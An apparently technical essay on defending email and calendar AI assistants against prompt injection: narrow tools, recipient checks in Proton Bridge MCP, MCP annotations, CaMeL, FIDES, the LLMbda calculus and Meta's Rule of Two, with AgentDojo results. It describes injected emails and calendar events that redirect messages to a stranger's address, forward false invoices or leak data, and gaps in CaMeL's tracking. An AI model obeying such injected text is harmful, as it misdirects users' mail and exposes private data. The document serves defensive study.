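Splitting tools seems to conflict with advice on helping models work accurately. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends a few tools that each handle a whole task. For example, it suggests replacing separate tools for listing users, listing events and creating an event with one `schedule_event` tool that finds a free time and books it. OpenAI likewise suggests combining functions that always run in sequence and making fewer than 20 available at the start of a turn. Claude Code has about 20 tools, and Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* explains that each new tool gives the model one more option to think about.

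This advice is meant to improve performance, but combining tools can also improve security. Suppose a `move_meeting` tool takes a guest's address, the current start time and the new one. Its code finds the budget review and, after the user approves, moves it and returns only the new time. The model never receives the description of the office chairs, which the separate `list_events` call would have returned. When two meetings match, the tool can return their times and let the user choose.

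Combining operations in one tool is a mistake when the user or the mail service needs to allow one and block another. A single tool that drafts and sends an email leaves no chance to check the draft before it goes out. A tool that can either read or delete messages, depending on an argument, needs permission to delete even when the user only wants to read.

Anthropic also found that Claude handles names or simple numbers more accurately than long random identifiers. The host application could therefore number the search results from 1 to 20 and hide the real message IDs from the model. This would also help with security, because an integer can't contain a file path.

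### Removing tools in Proton Bridge MCP

Proton Bridge MCP is a real mail connector with several of these restrictions. According to Considus' *Proton Bridge MCP, local AI access to Proton Mail*, it has thirty-odd tools. It offers them in three modes:

| Mode | Tools the assistant receives |
|---|---|
| `readonly` | None that can change mail or files |
| `organise` | Tools for filing, labeling and drafting, but not the five that send mail |
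| `full` | All of them |

Many servers list every tool and refuse the dangerous ones when the model calls them. Considus objects that such a refusal stays in the conversation, where it is "a thing you can argue with". This is a good argument against letting the model decide, but no text can change a refusal made in code. For example, Glama, a directory of MCP servers, lists another Proton Mail server with a read-only setting that makes every tool that changes something refuse to run. If its developer has put the check in each of those tools, a misled model can do no more damage there than in Considus' `readonly` mode.

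Removing the tools still saves space in the model's input, because their schemas are left out, and it keeps the model from wasting calls on them or looking for another way to do what the server has refused. The server must also reject calls to the tools it left off the list, since leaving a tool off doesn't disable it.

Considus describes `organise` as leaving out five tools, but its *How Proton Bridge MCP treats your mail* lists six that can send mail, including `unsubscribe`, which can send an unsubscribe request by email. It is therefore unclear whether `unsubscribe` is still available in this mode, and a user who relies on the mode should check. The tool never opens an unsubscribe link on the web, which is a sensible limit because opening one would tell the sender that someone had read the message.

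MCP supports this approach by letting a server return only the tools that the caller's scopes allow. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a stricter arrangement at GitHub, where agents get a read-only MCP server, a separate job with its own permissions performs the writes, and a gateway's allow-list determines which tools an agent sees. Only about 17% of users turn on GitHub's read-only mode, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), so the default matters more than whether the setting exists.

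A server's developer can also add tools later. Until recently, Google's Gmail server could draft mail but not send it. Kowalski (2026) reported in *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations* that Google added operations for sending, replying and forwarding to the server's documentation in late November. Users can no longer rely on that server not to send mail. A host application should keep its own list of permitted tools and ignore new ones until someone has reviewed them.

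### Where the server saw an address

Proton Bridge MCP records where it has seen each email address. If an address appears in the From, To, Cc or Reply-To header of a message, the server treats it as a correspondent's address and lets the assistant write to it. If the address has appeared only in the body of a message or in an attachment, the server refuses it as a recipient. No tool-call argument overrides the refusal, but the user can permit the address in a configuration file that the assistant can't access.

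This blocks a simple attack in which an email contains instructions for the assistant to forward all invoices to another address. Even if the model tries to follow them, the server won't send the message.

The connector's author calls the rule "a strong backstop rather than a force field" and gives two limits. The server checks a recipient only against messages it has read in the current session, so it doesn't refuse an address that appeared in none of them. An attacker can also put an address in a header, for instance by copying themselves on a message, and the server then treats that address as a correspondent's.

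Both limits matter in the Dana example. The vendor's text arrived through the calendar, so a server that reads only mail would have missed `office@stranger.example` and sent the email. If the vendor had written by email instead, the server would also have accepted the address in the From header.

The `create_draft` tool avoids both problems by accepting only recipients the user has already written to, because a stranger can put an address in a header but can't make the user write to it. But it also refuses far more often. Proton Bridge MCP lets the user answer a first email from a new client, while `create_draft` would refuse until the user had permitted the client's address.

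The connector sends email only from the user's own address and the address that owns their aliases, unless the user adds another in the configuration file. An injected instruction therefore can't make an email appear to come from the user's accountant. It can still make the user's own account send something harmful, and colleagues may trust that email more than one from the accountant.

The server logs every change and every refusal. It records recipients and subjects in full but only the length of the body, so that the log doesn't become a second copy of the mailbox. A user who saw a run of refused recipients would know that something in their mail was trying to redirect messages, even though nothing had gone out.

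### Rules and hints

The text in a tool's description only advises the model. Another Proton Mail server separates drafting from sending, and the tool descriptions in Glama's *Proton Mail Bridge MCP* include both advice and a warning about an enforced limit. One description tells the model to use `send_draft` as the last step, after creating and reviewing a draft. Another warns that the server will refuse to copy drafts to Proton if the user has disabled this. The model could ignore either sentence, but only the second describes a check that would stop it.

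Considus makes the same distinction about its own product. Its server labels text from attachments as untrusted, and the author compares the label to a "no junk mail" sticker on a letterbox.

MCP has four standard hints, called annotations, that describe a tool to the host application:

| Hint | Question it answers | If the developer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
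| `destructiveHint` | Could its changes destroy something? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside people or systems? | Yes |

The hints default to the worst case, although host applications vary in how strictly they follow these defaults. A malicious server can falsely label a data-deleting tool as read-only. When the protocol's designers discussed the hints, its co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how an application could use a flag that it can't trust. They decided to call every flag a hint and require host applications to distrust hints from untrusted servers. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* states more bluntly that applications should never base decisions about tool use on such hints.

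Hints from a trusted server can trigger real checks. According to *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line programming assistant, always asks for approval if a tool has `destructiveHint` set to true, even if the tool is also labeled read-only. It may run read-only tools without asking. Codex CLI enforces the approval rule, but whether the rule applies to the right tools depends on accurate labels.

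Developers may disagree about how to label mail tools. Model Context Protocol contrasts destructive changes with additive ones. Sending an email only adds a message, so a developer could reasonably set `destructiveHint` to false for `send_draft`. *Define tools* from OpenAI uses true for anything that is hard to reverse, which includes a sent email. The definitions of `openWorldHint` also differ, which affects `search_mail`. Under Model Context Protocol, the hint should warn that a result may contain untrusted content, while *Define tools* uses it for tools that can affect outside systems. A search doesn't affect outside systems, so under the OpenAI definition the host application would get no warning that the results may contain text from strangers.

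The labels are optional in MCP, but OpenAI requires them for listed plugins and says that wrong or missing labels are a common reason for rejection. It also says they don't replace authorization, input validation or confirmation.

Vendors also disagree about how often to ask the user for approval. Model Context Protocol recommends confirmation for sensitive operations. *Safety in building agents* tells developers to have users approve every operation, including reads. Nylas, which sells connections to mail and calendar accounts, suggests human approval for the 5 to 10 percent of actions that could do serious harm, and a recipient allow-list in code for the rest. Nylas' advice fits better with the evidence that people stop reading approval prompts they see all day.

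Microsoft's advice on MCP focuses on infrastructure outside the tool, such as gateways and a registry of approved definitions. The company also filters mail before an assistant can read it. Touil (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports that its Defender service caught almost 10,000 prompt injection attempts by email in four weeks and now quarantines such messages. That figure excludes the attempts Defender missed, which a tool's design has to handle.

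No label or schema on a single tool describes the risk of a whole session. A carefully designed calendar tool doesn't help much if the assistant can also run any command. Model Context Protocol cites a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that ran code on the user's computer.

### What each rule would have stopped

This table shows how the redesigned tools would handle failures from earlier products and examples. "Narrow tools" means the separate mail tools, which cannot delete messages, attach files or run general commands. In the "no send tool" column, the assistant can only write drafts.

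| Failure | Narrow tools | No send tool | Only past recipients | Fixed sender | Event limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A search turns into a deletion | Stopped | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| OpenClaw deletes Yue's mail | Stopped | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| A server saves an attachment outside its folder | Stopped | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
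| Dana's email goes to a stranger | Untouched | Reduced | Stopped | Untouched | Untouched |
| An assistant forwards a false invoice to accounts payable | Reduced | Reduced | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Gemini copies private meetings into a new event | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Reduced |
| Copilot puts private data in an image address | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
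| A summary repeats a criminal's payment request | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| A malicious connector copies every sent email | Untouched | Stopped | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Cost to the user | Some requests fit no tool | User sends every draft | New recipients need permission | Other accounts need setting up | Agendas by hand, new guests refused |

The sender rule stopped none of these failures because none involved a forged sender. It is still worth having because it takes little effort to add and prevents a different kind of fraud. Narrow tools reduce the risk of the invoice attack but don't eliminate it, since a model that can't forward the PDF could still retype the invoice's details in a new email. Without a send tool, both misdirected emails become drafts, which the user might still send without reading them closely. Removing the malicious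 connector's send tool would also remove the only reason to install the connector.

Stopping leaks through web addresses requires separate controls on images, links and network access. These controls are hard to get right, even in a tool designed to prevent leaks. The precautions in Claude's tool for fetching web pages had impressed Willison, but in 2026 he reported that Ayush Paul had found a hole in them.

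The most noticeable drawback is that the rule blocks some legitimate recipients. An office manager who mostly writes to the same 50 people may see one blocked address a week, but a recruiter who contacts ten new candidates a day would see ten a day and would soon look for a way to turn the rule off. The host application can avoid many of these blocks by accepting any address that the user typed in the request. The user would first have to approve an address that a candidate put in an attached résumé, because the same rule has to block an attacker's address in an attached invoice.

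## Checking where each argument came from

To accept an address because the user typed it, the host application has to know where the value in the `to` field came from. A finished tool call doesn't contain that information. Several systems now record the source of every value and check it before a tool runs.

### A plan made before any mail is read

The best-known of these systems is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025. It builds on a design with two language models that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In his design, a privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads outside text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The host application stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as `$email-summary-1`, and the privileged model can pass along a name without seeing the text it stands for.

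This split keeps a stranger's email from adding a tool call, but it doesn't protect the arguments of the calls the user wanted. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) reproduces an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and instructions in the notes could make it return an attacker's address instead.

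CaMeL handles a request in five steps:

1. The privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from an email, the quarantined model extracts it in a format that the program specifies.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
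5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags of the arguments against a policy for that tool.

The designers call the tags capabilities. Hardy's capabilities granted access to a file, whereas these describe a piece of data.

### The reminder to Bob

Suppose the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. Adapted from Willison's version, the program looks roughly like this:

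```python
mail = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", mail,
                                returns="email address")
send_email(to=address, subject="Tomorrow",
           body="A reminder that we meet tomorrow.")
```

The interpreter might record these tags:

| Value | Source | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mail` | The mailbox | No | The user and the sender |
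| `address` | `mail` | No | The user and the sender |
| Subject and body | The user's request | Yes | Anyone |

The policy always allows `get_last_email`, but `send_email` needs a trusted recipient. Because `address` came from an email, the interpreter compares it with the addresses already trusted under the user's policies. If Bob's address is among them, the system sends the reminder without asking the user. If not, the user has to approve it.

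Now suppose the latest email came from the webinar vendor and caused the quarantined model to return the wrong address, `office@stranger.example`. The program still tries to send one reminder with the same text, because the privileged model wrote the program and the text before the email was opened. Only the address has changed, and the policy stops the call until the user approves it. The policy would not stop the call if the vendor's email had substituted the address of another trusted contact, and that person would receive a harmless reminder meant for Bob.

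### Who may read the message

Even a trusted recipient shouldn't receive everything in the mailbox. A second rule therefore requires every recipient to be among the permitted readers of the body. If the body draws on $n$ sources, $S_i$ is the set of people who may read source $i$, and $R$ is the set of recipients, the call may run only if

$$R \subseteq S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \cdots \cap S_n$$

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with three colleagues. Alex asks an assistant to handle unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. The permitted readers of an email are its sender and recipients. The assistant reads both emails and proposes a reply to Marco:

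```text
REFUSED unless Alex approves
  to:                 Marco
  sources:            Priya's email   (Alex, Priya)
                      Marco's email   (Alex, Marco)
  permitted readers:  Alex
```

If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the same reply could go out:

```text
ALLOWED
  to:                 Marco
  sources:            Priya's email   (Alex, Priya, Marco)
                      Marco's email   (Alex, Marco)
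  permitted readers:  Alex, Marco
```

Nobody attacked Alex in this example. The rule also catches the model's own mistakes, because it depends only on where the text came from and where it is going.

The rule can be too strict. In the first case, the assistant couldn't reply to Priya either, since she isn't a permitted reader of Marco's email. It could answer her if it handled the two emails separately.

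### FIDES and the ordinary agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies both kinds of check. Its planning model chooses each call after seeing the previous result, much as the assistant did when it moved Dana's meeting. If part of a result is less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. For example, the model could see the ID and time of the vendor's webinar but not its description.

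For some requests, the planner needs information from the hidden text. Suppose the user asks the assistant to look for a meeting request in the last three emails and create an event if it finds one. A quarantined model first returns yes or no, and the planner receives only that result. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. A stranger could cause an unwanted event with false details, but couldn't get the planner to forward the mailbox. The developer has to explicitly allow the yes-or-no result in the policy, on the grounds that it carries only one bit of untrusted information.

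FIDES uses two main rules. A tool call with serious consequences must come from a trusted context, and outgoing data may reach only its permitted readers. The reader rule alone would not stop an email from getting the assistant to delete a meeting. If FIDES used only the trust rule, the assistant could still disclose private data, but only in a trusted context, where Costa and colleagues assume that the user intended the disclosure.

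Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can enforce "explicit secrecy", which means that private data doesn't flow directly to places where outsiders can see it. The proof assumes correct labels and a model that always gives the same answer to the same input. It doesn't cover what an outsider could infer from the timing or choice of tool calls. If the assistant emails a supplier only when a private meeting is on the calendar, the supplier could learn about the meeting from the email's arrival. They decided against a stronger guarantee because it would block almost any outgoing call after the assistant had read private data.

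### Simpler patterns

A developer can get some of this protection without labeling every value. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns that share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
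|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks a predefined action and never sees the result | Nothing through tool results, but the assistant can't summarize mail |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | Change some arguments, such as an email's body |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each item and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the model misjudge that item |
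| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans, and a quarantined model reads | Falsify an extracted value or a draft |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Falsify values, unless policies check them |
| Context minimization | The host application removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Mislead the model through the results |

These protections work only if the host application enforces the separation. The last pattern instead guards against malicious or carelessly pasted prompts from the user.

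For an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider plan-then-execute, dual LLM and code-then-execute. In one example, the user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The plan fixes the boss's address before the assistant reads the calendar, so a malicious invitation can't redirect the email, but the invitation can still rewrite the schedule the boss receives.

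The sequence of actions in an assistant with calendar and email access probably rarely needs to depend on untrusted text. When Costa and colleagues classified the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, the right tool calls depended on the data in only 5% of the office tasks, compared with 44% of the banking tasks.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a guarantee for plan-then-execute agents. If the host application permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call, and does so no later than the first untrusted read, someone who sees the contents and order of the agent's messages can't learn more through an injection than through the same agent's normal behavior. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single call and that the model's decision to obey doesn't depend on private data or earlier refusals.

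The obvious drawback is that the assistant can't answer an email after reading it. Dongol also studies agents that keep the sending tool but need the user's approval. If the approval covers any use of the tool, an injected call can use up that approval and send private data before the planned reply goes out. Requiring approval of the exact reply prevents this, though someone who can time the messages may still learn a little.

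### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler still. Without supervision, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

Meta drew partly on Willison's "lethal trifecta", but the last of Meta's three properties also covers actions that leak nothing, such as deleting a meeting. Meta's example is an "Email-Bot" that has all three properties because it reads incoming mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. The developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep private data away from it, or let it send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Only the last option suits an ordinary inbox.

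The rule is easy to apply because a developer can count the properties before writing any code. It is meant to prevent the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and it depends on the restrictions working. Meta warns that a user may approve an action blindly, and that the rule doesn't address less serious outcomes such as false information in an answer.

### A proof for every program

Tracking is easy to get wrong, and Garby and colleagues found several gaps in CaMeL's interpreter. When a program made a decision based on a secret, CaMeL updated the tags of variables that changed, but not of those that would have changed if the decision had gone the other way, so a variable's unchanged value could reveal the secret. CaMeL also retried failed programs from outside the interpreter, where nothing tracked what each failure revealed. An untrusted value also became trusted when a program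 inserted it into a longer string.

Their alternative is the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. A computer-checked proof covers every program in the language, including code that the model writes during a run.

To see what it guarantees, compare two runs that differ only in something an observer may not see, such as the PIN for Dana's meeting. Let $\mu(q)$ and $\nu(q)$ be the probabilities of each outcome $q$ that the observer can see. Let $d_\mu$ and $d_\nu$ be the probabilities that the runs don't finish, for example because a policy stops them. Then

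$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_q |\mu(q)-\nu(q)| \le \frac{d_\mu+d_\nu}{2}$$

If both runs always finish, the right side is zero, so the observer sees the same outcomes with the same probabilities whatever the PIN is. FIDES does not guarantee this for decisions that depend on private data. The LLMbda guarantee still holds only if the developer labels the data sources correctly and puts a check on every sensitive tool.

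Assistants sometimes need to use an untrusted value as an argument, so the language has an `endorse` command that marks the value as trusted. For example, a quarantined model might sort an email into one of eight categories, which the assistant then uses as the subject of its reply. The email's sender can influence the choice, but it carries at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of information. Endorsing a value doesn't weaken the protection of secrets, but it can let a stranger choose an argument. A program that endorses whole email addresses would therefore lose the protection that Bob's reminder needed.

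### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The completion rates below are for tests without attacks, and the last column is the plain average of the office, travel, banking and Slack results.

| Assistant | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Average, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 152 | 75% | 84% |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 0 | 37% | 42% |
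| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 61% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 59% | 50% |

They report that FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than that of the basic assistant with the same policy checks. Compared with an unprotected assistant, its rate was 34 points lower overall and 16 points lower in the office setting. Some failures were by design, as when a banking task told the assistant to follow instructions in a file. In others, GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, did better.

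Costa and colleagues excluded from their attack counts any cases they thought AgentDojo had misclassified, including three against FIDES with policy checks. They also labeled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. The count of zero successful attacks therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right. A developer who labels a real mailbox has no such list of attacks to work from.

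For CaMeL, Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo but give no figure for an unprotected assistant. Garby and colleagues provide a better comparison, though only for banking. They ran CaMeL in 2026 with its policies on and off, alongside Randori, an agent they wrote in the LLMbda calculus. These are the results with GPT-5.2:

| System | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
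|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 231 |
| Randori | 36 of 48 (75%) | 2 of 432 |

The 48 attempts are 16 tasks run three times each, so the completion rates are uncertain by roughly 20 to 25 percentage points either way. Randori's lead over CaMeL without policies is therefore weak evidence that it completes more tasks. The drop in completion rate when CaMeL's policies are on is more convincing because it also appeared with a second model.

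CaMeL resisted nearly every attack even with its policies off. Garby and colleagues explain that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call or file that the user's task would never involve. Making the plan first usually stops those attacks. The policies matter when the task already includes the tool the attacker wants, as Bob's reminder does, but they also make many legitimate tasks fail.

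### From research to products

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that developers could use FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. A developer labels the data that each tool returns and specifies which tools must not receive untrusted or private data. The framework can block a call that breaks these rules or ask the user about it.

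If the developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its results as trusted and public, so one unlabeled mail tool could let every stranger's email count as trusted text. Microsoft is considering a stricter default. "Untrusted and private" would be much safer for mail, because the developer would notice a forgotten label when a call failed.

Microsoft has also built an experimental version into GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line programming assistant, and GitHub's MCP server can now attach labels to its results. Microsoft plans to work with the MCP community on a common format. A shared format would especially help mail connectors, because the server has the sender's identity but the host application has to enforce the policy.

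*SPA* (2026) extends plan-first tracking to agents that continue across several requests, where text from an earlier task can affect a later one. *Sightline* (2026) is designed to reduce "label creep", in which a result inherits labels from inputs it didn't use, as Alex's reply to Priya might. In a test on recorded AgentDojo runs, a FIDES-style policy that used Sightline's labels blocked all 34 attack calls. But Sightline only estimates which inputs matter, and it kept the labels of almost all the attack data rather than all of it, so it gives up some certainty for convenience.

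### Problems that labels don't solve

**False summaries.** A user might ask the assistant to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague. FIDES can lock the recipient and keep the emails away from the planner, but one email could still make the quarantined model write a false or empty summary, and no rule forbids sending it. Costa and colleagues reply that a stricter policy could require trusted arguments as well, but this would block every summary of a stranger's email. Tallam and Miller suggest scanning the assistant's answers for suspicious instructions, but this wouldn't catch a summary that just leaves out an important fact. Provenance does record which emails went into a summary, so the host application can list them beside it.

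**"Do what Bob's email asks."** Here the user wants untrusted text to decide what happens. Costa and colleagues let the quarantined model choose from a fixed list of tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding an email, so Bob's email can select a task but not invent one. This doesn't establish whether the request is legitimate. Both successful attacks on Randori came from one such case, in which the user told the agent to make a payment according to a file and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Garby and colleagues consider this outside what data-flow rules can prevent, and CaMeL's designers excluded the same case from their threat model. That seems reasonable, since a genuine change of payment details can come from the same place as a fraudulent one, and the user has to check with Bob to tell which it is.

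Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL also assumes everything the user types can be trusted. If a user pastes an attacker's text into the chat, that text gets the user's authority. They propose screening the prompt first, but the host application could also let users mark pasted text as untrusted.

CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain security policies. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says this makes him "deeply nervous" and hopes for well-chosen defaults. One obvious default is to allow an email's contents to be sent to its sender and recipients, since they can already read it. Other tools take more work. To add a server to Microsoft's labeling gateway, a developer has to describe each tool's output, write a function that assigns labels, and choose or write a policy. Microsoft suggests deriving some of this from MCP's tool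 hints, but developers fill in those hints inconsistently.

*Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, from UMass, describes a different approach at Google, a policy engine that compares each proposed call with the user's intent and with rules in plain language. Such rules are easier to write than code. But judging a call against someone's intent requires interpretation, so this check can't offer the same kind of guarantee as comparing labels.

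A policy that sends every doubtful call to the user brings back the problem of users approving calls out of habit, as the CaMeL paper also acknowledges. Microsoft argues that labels let an assistant ask less often, mainly when an action would reveal information to someone who couldn't already see it. The question can also show where the data came from. But in the current version of FIDES in Agent Framework, once an untrusted email enters the conversation, everything after it counts as untrusted by default, so an inbox assistant could soon be asking about every sensitive call.

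Tallam and Miller would divide actions by risk. Reading would need only a basic check, changes within the user's own account might need a quick confirmation, and sending email would always require approval in more than one step. In a mail assistant, users would then face the most approval steps for the action they request most often. Labels on individual values allow a finer distinction. Dana's address came from the guest list of a meeting the user had organized, and the new time came from the user's own request, so a policy could allow that email without asking for approval. It would require approval for `office@stranger.example`, which came from a vendor's description of office chairs.
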